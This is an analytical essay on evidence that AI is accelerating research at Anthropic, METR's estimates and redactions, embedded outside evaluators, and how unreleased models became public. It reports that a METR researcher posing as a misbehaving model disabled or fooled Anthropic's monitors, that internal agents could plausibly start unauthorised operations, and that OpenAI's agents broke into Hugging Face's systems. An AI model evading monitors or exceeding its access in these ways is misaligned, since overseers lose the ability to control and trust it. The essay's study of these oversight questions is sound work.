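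That method requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tests is spread out, and the result depends heavily on it. If an analyst assumes that the hardest tests are far harder than the rest, the models that pass them will be rated far above earlier models and recent progress will look steep, whereas assuming that they are only a little harder makes the same results look like modest progress. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

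Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later change. Alternatively, it said, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

The old pace, b, is uncertain, and every ratio depends on it. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If that stretch was not typical, b is too low and the acceleration looks larger than it was.

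So 1.9 is a reasonable but imprecise central figure. METR's overall judgement of about two also drew on evidence it could not publish, and readers cannot tell how much that evidence added.

### What the internal models add

People who follow only public models could already see a change in Anthropic's trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist uses Epoch's public index and finds a break in late 2025. It is harder to tell what kind of break it was.

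Mythos Preview makes it difficult to tell whether the pace of progress has changed lastingly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the model's arrival as a leap and notes that it completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours. The paper also warns that the model might be an outlier, and that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later. One exceptional model can raise a trend line without any lasting change in the pace.

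Scores from later models are needed to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic's scores jumped 7 points in April 2026 and then kept rising at the old 15.5 points a year. Now suppose instead that there was no jump, but the pace rose to 29.5 points a year in October 2025. In both cases, the scores would be 7 points above the old trend in April 2026, so nobody could tell the two apart then. By October 2026, the scores would still be 7 points above the trend in the first case but 14 points above it in the second. The newest models are therefore needed to settle the question, and those are the models a company is most likely to be keeping internal.

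Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, applies this to METR's chart. Mowshowitz argues that once the chart includes internal models, it no longer supports the view that Mythos brought a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. That view was still defensible with public models alone. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from roughly 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to METR's 1.9. The numerical change is small, but it matters more for later progress, because progress returns to its old speed after a jump but not after a change of slope.

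dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to make use of the new model raises the ratio to 1.69. When the Mythos models are left out, the remaining models rise by 34.8 points a year, which is faster than the Mythos line and would take them past it before long. dprkay suspects that they are partly catching up, because Anthropic can now use Mythos to train its smaller models. Some of the measured acceleration may therefore come from weaker models catching up, and the company's best models may be advancing more slowly than the 1.9 figure suggests.

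dprkay's own guess is that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. The error bars are wide enough to allow this, and wide enough to allow several other stories.

### How much of it is due to AI

A company can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

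The main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, so the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Even METR's November figures are therefore consistent with the statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, if that statement refers only to AI's contribution. The safety policy instead compares overall progress with the old rate and requires only that AI be a plausible main cause, so Anthropic could cross the threshold even if AI alone had less than doubled the pace.

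nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause at all. OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time for anyone to credit them. Each company has had one such doubling. On this account Anthropic's may be the same change in training methods arriving a year later. It would also help to explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up during the period that serves as the baseline.

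This is a serious alternative, and it is consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. A new training method would make the line steeper but still straight, whereas the line should keep bending upwards if AI is speeding up the work of building better AI. One year of data with very wide error bars is not yet enough to tell which is happening. One of the Anthropic researchers in METR's report named a favourite explanation, but as dprkay noticed, the public text reads only "[redacted non-AI factor]".

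Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI quadruples effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. But a company whose researchers have four times as many ideas to test has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. If it quadruples computing power too, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration when this extra computing is counted separately.

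The dispute is partly about how to divide credit for the speed-up between AI and the extra chips, because the company would have had less reason to buy those chips if AI had not made its researchers faster. It still matters for policy because, if the speed-up needs a growing supply of computing power for experiments, a regulator could slow it by limiting that supply. Tadepalli favours this kind of rule.

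### Why staff report much bigger numbers

Anthropic's employees report speed-ups far greater than twofold. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An earlier survey had drawn complaints for similar reasons, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long staff had spent answering it.

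Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains how large individual gains can coexist with a much smaller gain for the company. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used in training and on software improvements that get more out of that power. If the two contributed equally to past progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress while computing power grows at its old rate. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

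Better software depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, speeding up software by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the software speed-up, which gives four to nine for labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the labour factor today might be about ten.

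Cotra says this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's 12. The agreement isn't strong support for either number, since Cotra starts by assuming that AI has doubled progress and the 12 comes from an emoji poll. But it does remove an apparent contradiction, because an engineer can finish in an afternoon what used to take a week and still wait just as long as before for the training run.

In August, outsiders could have told that Anthropic was speeding up, but not whether it was near its own threshold. Anthropic had published a figure showing that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa used that figure and standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). The result depends on the new code being as good and as compact as the old, and Kwa noted that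 others at METR disagreed with it. It also concerned only researchers' output, which on Cotra's arithmetic can more than double while the company's overall progress rises by much less.

### The gap in months

The AECI also offers a way to measure how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Brinton, whose reading of METR's chart suggested that most employees had Model 4 by late September, puts the gap at about 5 points. Turning points into months means choosing a rate of progress:

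| Pace relative to the old one | Points a year | Months in a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old pace) | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 23.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 29.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 43.4 | 1.4 |

The same gap is therefore about four months at Anthropic's earlier pace of progress, or about two at its current pace. The two-month figure is the better guide to how soon a public model might catch up, provided that Anthropic releases its models promptly. The internal model is equally far ahead in ability under either figure, and by Epoch's old conversion it could handle tasks about twice as long, so the smaller number is not reassuring.

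dprkay's redrawn chart shows Anthropic's recent models rising by about 29 points a year, which agrees with 1.9 times the old rate of 15.5. The 5-point figure is less certain than the yearly rates because it comes from reading a plot. An error of one point changes the answer by more than three weeks at the old pace and by nearly two weeks at the new one.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. dprkay compared two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, with public models of the same date and found them only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites a similar figure from the August report, which put Model 2 about 1.5 points ahead and described this as about a month of progress. That is correct at the old pace, but at the new pace 1.5 points is less than three weeks of progress.

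These smaller gaps do not refute Brinton's figure. dprkay suspects that Model 4 belongs to the larger Mythos family, and the gap should widen when staff get such a model and narrow when the public gets something similar. But because the gap changes, a disclosure about Model 2 in August was a poor guide to the company's lead in late September. The index also leaves out the extra computing power that staff can give a model.

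### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

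The missing parts include some that outsiders would most like to check. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI are gone, and Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is gone too. Readers can still see METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but almost none of the reasoning behind it.

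METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

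This is believable for much of the material. A description of which training methods had worked, or of how Anthropic divides its computing power, could save a competitor months of work. Readers lose the most on the question of causes. They can roughly check the 1.9 against public scores, but they have only METR's word for the 80%.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, since METR based its conclusion partly on the redacted evidence. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together, so the full report might not settle the argument.

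### Was the August statement misleading?

Anthropic's public and private accounts appear to conflict. The company said publicly that the speed-up was below two, but wrote privately that it might be above two, the point at which its own safety policy required it to take notice. The competitive reason for the redactions does not explain withholding this admission, because a rival would learn no technique from it.

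Some of the evidence favors Anthropic. Its central estimate was below two, and it thought any error was more likely to be in the other direction. Reporting its best guess was not lying, and METR's much longer study ended with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also gave METR the private report, without which no outsider could make this comparison. It later moved away from its August position. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 in late September. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, reading METR's report a few days later, thought the company had already met it.

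The evidence fits careless or convenient rounding better than an attempt to hide a large advance. Anthropic truthfully told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but it was wrong to give the estimate without the uncertainty. If a company's best guess is 1.97 and its policy changes at 2, readers most need to know that the company cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on. "Not yet by a factor of 2" suggests that it can.

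Well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz, who thinks the public signs were plain enough, was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many others, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The August wording cannot fully explain the underestimates, since even "significantly faster" implied more than 1.15. Many experts evidently did not take Anthropic's own description at face value until an outside evaluator had seen the data.

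METR's review corrected Anthropic's August report twelve weeks later. At the new pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have gained nearly seven AECI points in that time, more than the gap Brinton measured between the company's internal and public models.

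## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR could correct Anthropic's August account only because Anthropic had let it read the private account. An evaluator in that position sees what the company will not publish and reports its own conclusions. The public then relies on the evaluator's word instead of the company's. This is an improvement if the evaluator saw enough and had no strong reason to go easy on the company.

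### How METR vouched for what it could not print

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined the AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with computer tools, that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR went about it in five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
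2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. It could redact a fact or let METR print it anonymously.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a courtesy, and the companies had no right to approve the text. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.
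5. METR declared whether the missing facts mattered. Except where the report noted otherwise, it said, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions.

The procedure lets METR use withheld facts in reaching its conclusions. For example, if METR learns that a company leaves its agents unmonitored at weekends, it can consider this when judging the risk, even if the company won't let it publish the fact. If the judgement depends heavily on that fact, METR must tell readers that something important is missing. Readers therefore know whether the published evidence is roughly enough to support the conclusion. Some earlier agreements gave METR less freedom because it had to submit certain evaluation reports to the company for approval.

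The declaration's reliability depends on METR's judgment of what is important. METR admits that companies removed some interesting details and that it did not qualify the declaration as a result. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies' capabilities, so the report was unlikely to reveal whether one was far ahead of the others.

Companies may also leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether METR never approached a company missing from such a report or whether the company withdrew after seeing its private report. Like the managers with bad news in Dye's model, a company that dislikes its assessment can therefore pass for one that METR never assessed.

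### What METR found inside

Agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They did best on tasks whose results were easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or optimising code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they completed software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to predict what an opponent would do.

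METR based this on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and on what the companies told it about everyday use. In one benchmark, the agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Outsiders can run many such tests themselves once a model is public, but they cannot test how well a company monitors its own agents. To test this, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's private notes, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find the same thing very hard, because they have to reason in text that a monitor can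 read. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had run a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities.

On loss of control, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made those operations very hard to shut down.

This is better evidence against a large hidden advance than anything the companies published themselves, because METR had access to the unreleased models. But METR relied on each company to provide its best model, and a company could presumably have withheld one it wanted to conceal. The report also appeared nine weeks after the period it covered. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the meantime, so the public first learned of that model from its developer.

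### The terms of October 2026

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. METR published its approach to such work on 14 October. In November, it used a right to disclose redactions that was based on this approach. In the spring, it had mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

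Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the next day that the access had begun. Six METR employees received company hardware and workspace, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could require some redactions. Both are true, so METR can report that a risk is high, but Anthropic can prevent it from publishing the reason.

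Anthropic says it aims to have outside evaluators understand its systems as well as it does. Achieving this would not narrow the gap between the company's internal and public capabilities, but someone outside the company would know how large that gap was.

Meanwhile, on 29 September, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection that it asks for:

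- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The auditor's task here is to find out whether the controls work, not to report how capable the models are. A company could apparently keep the pledge by having the auditor report only to the board committee, without the public learning anything. The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

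OpenAI describes its own programme as a way of meeting the Accord. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of organisations but objects that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and METR sets its own priorities within that run.

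Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would cover an engineer's passing remark that a stronger model was already running. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

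### What the company still controls

An embedded evaluator is a guest, and under all of these arrangements the host keeps control of four things:

- Entry: the company decides whom to invite and when. Besides METR, Anthropic chose SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models.
- Scope: Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during METR's autumn assessment, and OpenAI chose to start METR on one training run.
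- Redaction: the company can remove non-public information, as Anthropic did extensively in November.
- Termination: the spring pilot let companies leave without anyone finding out, and no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's present access.

Control over scope is the most useful of these to a company with something to hide. An evaluator who has read a passage can warn readers that the company redacted it, but can't warn them about a model it has never heard of. Broad access to internal tools therefore matters more than a generous right to publish, because evaluators who can look around may find things that nobody thought to show them.

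Now that Anthropic has announced METR's presence, ending METR's arrangement would be more awkward because journalists would ask why its team left early. That is a real deterrent, though a company under enough pressure might accept the bad publicity.

### The dispute over METR's independence

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) rejected the arrangement in mid-September, before Anthropic had published METR's terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

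Gyges considers METR's closeness to AI companies the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would generally have to keep an accountant off an audit if that accountant had lived with or dated the people being audited. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard.

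Money is part of the same complaint. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which are their main product. Gyges also traces a less direct connection through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, under an earlier name, funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects Coefficient always meant this money for METR but concedes there is no proof.

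METR's account of its finances addresses some of this. METR is funded by donations from many foundations and individuals and by a small contract from the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so ten million dollars is significant but is not its only funding.

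Under Anthropic's own published criteria, evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial part, apart from its free use of models, but does less well on the operational part because it needs continued access to do its work. It has said that its need for good relations influenced its design of the spring pilot, including the option of a silent exit.

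Accenture is harder to classify as an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that there is no settled system for paying for independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. If any of Anthropic's investment pays for Accenture's evaluators, it is difficult to see how they could be financially independent of Anthropic.

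METR's published findings about Anthropic have not been especially lenient, even though social ties are a reason to expect leniency. In May, METR (2026) publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold. A friendly evaluator could have avoided both statements. Still, the public sees only the criticism METR chose to publish, and METR admits that it left some out. Its record makes gross favouritism unlikely but doesn't rule out a milder form.

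Whether Gyges's point about numbers holds depends on what the evaluators are asked to do. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A handful of people was enough to question Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up, because the question was well defined and most of the data already existed. But under Amodei's plan, evaluators would report incidents and verify commitments on a continuing basis, and six people cannot keep watch over everything that thousands of colleagues build. Gyges is right about that broader job, at least until evaluators have far more staff.

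### Auditors and bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Gyges calls the comparison dishonest. The passage Gyges quotes claims only that embedding outsiders has a precedent in banking. But bank supervisors and embedded evaluators differ greatly in power. Financial auditors, who examine a company's accounts for its investors, are another natural comparison. The table uses American practice.

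| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed company | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment | Anthropic | The company's board | A government agency |
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | The company | The agency, in some cases from fees on banks |
| Can the company end it? | Yes | Yes, but it must report the change publicly | No |
| What the public sees | A report with redactions | The accounts and a signed opinion | Very little, apart from formal orders |
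| Main power | To publish conclusions | To refuse a clean opinion | To order changes |

Auditors take money from the companies they judge, and mostly outside checks keep them reasonably honest. The law forbids certain investments and family ties, a public body inspects their work, and investors can sue them. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, but no outside body inspects its work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest, which would be a cheap way to provide some of the missing oversight.

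Auditors also have accounting rules to check against. These rules define revenue and debt, so two competent auditors with the same books should reach similar answers. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An auditor's clean opinion can fit on a page because readers know which rules the accounts had to follow, but a one-page verdict that a model is safe enough, or that progress has not doubled, would leave readers guessing what the evaluator meant.

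Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, but they can order a bank to act, so its customers may benefit from findings they never read. METR has no such power. Its influence depends on other people reading its findings and acting on them, so redaction harms its work more than secrecy harms a bank examiner's.

### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Cotra, who ran the process that produced the Frontier Risk Report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Cotra's reason is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Evaluators should therefore act more like scientists who test hypotheses than inspectors who certify claims.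 Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on every difficult question.

There are also reasons for confidentiality, and they are why companies need embedded evaluators. An evaluator can read, on the public's behalf, material that Anthropic withholds because it could be misused or is commercially sensitive.

Even that much sharing risks leaks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the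 most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence, and some answer these concerns better than others. One is that competitors would learn safety methods from each other. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers study rivals' public reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. This argument is persuasive for safeguards, since everyone gains when other developers adopt a better way to monitor agents, but much less so for evidence about capability, which could help rivals make faster progress.

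Cotra also argues that published evidence would let outside scientists take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain less than company staff from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Confidential access for six people cannot replace their participation. But a company can sometimes redact details without shutting outsiders out. METR (2026) read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing them would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding. It also checked Anthropic's labels and noted that one passage marked as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive.

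The remaining reason is that readers could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and nobody will be able to tell. This bears on Gyges's complaint, because METR's friendships matter less when it publishes its evidence and any competent reader can notice a conclusion that is too kind. If the evidence is secret, readers can rely only on METR's independence, as they had to in November on the causes of Anthropic's speed-up.

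Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) also discusses a far more radical proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this proposal, everyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run roughly the same experiments. That would largely remove the need for go-betweens, but it depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly. Without one, a company that opened its research would be giving it to rivals who had promised nothing in return.

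A more modest remedy is to have a second evaluator read the same hidden evidence and state separately whether it supports the first one's conclusion. This would reveal nothing more to the public, though one more organisation would have to keep the evidence secret. OpenAI has four assessors, enough to try this, but it has given each a separate focus, so they will mostly not check one another's work.

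## How unreleased models became known

Most people don't have an embedded evaluator's access. They have learned of unreleased models when a company announced a result, a reporter found an unprotected data store, AI agents broke into another company's systems, or employees talked about them.

The table measures each delay from the earliest date at which there is evidence that the model or result existed inside the company. The true start is usually earlier, so most of the delays are minimums.

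| Case | Inside by | Public from | Delay | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Under 3 weeks | The company's choice |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 | 26 March (leak), 7 April (announcement) | About 4 weeks, then 6 | An accident, then the company's choice |
| OpenAI's model in the Hugging Face intrusion | 26 June 2026 | 21 July 2026 | At least 25 days | The intrusion |
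| OpenAI's hundreds of proofs | Unclear | 6 October 2026 | Unclear | The company's choice |
| Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 15 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 5 days | A staff member, who first asked the chief executive |
| The models described to Axios | Unclear | 24 November 2026 | Unclear | Insiders talking to a reporter |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Summer 2026 | 2 December 2026 | About 10 weeks or more | A government warning, then the companies |

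The delays measure different things. One proof stayed private for five days, while Anthropic kept a whole model from public view for four weeks.

### Results in mathematics

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the human contestants did, with no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, nine days later.

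The result was at most three weeks old because the contest problems were new that month, but the ability may have been older. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three began the work a few months before the contest. A project that small can produce a striking capability while very few colleagues know about it.

Wei said OpenAI would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* pointed out that outsiders could hardly verify the claim until then, and cited an earlier OpenAI claim as a reason for wanting to. In December 2024, OpenAI had said that its o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured a score of about 10%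 the following April.

In 2026 OpenAI began to make such announcements regularly. In May it published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. An unreleased model had found the disproof while the company was evaluating the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On 8 September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also from an unreleased model. Hundreds of proofs followed on 6 October, and Mills credits them to "an unreleased OpenAI model".

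It is unclear how long before 6 October the model had found these proofs, or whether the same model had solved Navier–Stokes. If so, OpenAI had had it for at least four weeks. A reader who followed all these announcements would have known that OpenAI's internal models were extraordinarily good at mathematics and getting better, but could not have counted the models or put them in order.

Competition also affected the timing. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The complaint accompanied a hastily published version of the pair's results. One group's announcement can therefore lead another to release work it was not yet ready to show.

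Alpöge was also responsible for the Riemann proof. By then the public knew that Anthropic had a research version of Claude and that someone had set it to work on the problem, because the company had written about it on 10 August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. But it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of those points that behave as the hypothesis predicts.

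The proof came 102 days after that post. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Dario Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce". Anthropic was about to go public, and did so on Thursday, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. On Friday, Alpöge posted a four-page note on a personal website, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof.

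Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reported that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but added, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." The chief executive knew about the staff disclosure in advance, and its date seems to have depended on a share sale and on how long one mathematician was willing to wait. People who bought shares on Thursday did so before the best-known achievement of the company's AI became public.

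Outsiders still could not tell whether the version that failed in August was the one that succeeded in November. If it was the same version, more computing power or better direction from Alpöge may explain the success. If it was a new one, Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in three months. Alpöge mentioned that the work had produced more than 250,000 pages, which suggests heavy use of computing power, but a page count gives only a poor estimate of the amount.

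### The Mythos leak

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for about a month when Fortune (2026) revealed that it existed. Fortune reporter Bea Nolan had found descriptions of the model in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers examined the material at the magazine's request. Quartz reports that one of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted nearly 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that had never appeared on the company's public pages. Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error" in setting up an outside content-management tool, and restricted access after Fortune contacted the company.

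Anthropic then confirmed that the model was real, calling it "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date". It also said that "early access customers" were already trying it, so some outsiders had known about the model before the leak, presumably under a promise of confidentiality.

The files included a draft blog post about the model, so Anthropic was evidently preparing to tell the public. It officially announced Mythos on 7 April, twelve days after the leak. The accident probably affected when people heard about Mythos more than whether they did. It also let them read a description that the company had not finished editing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the leaked material indicated Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models.

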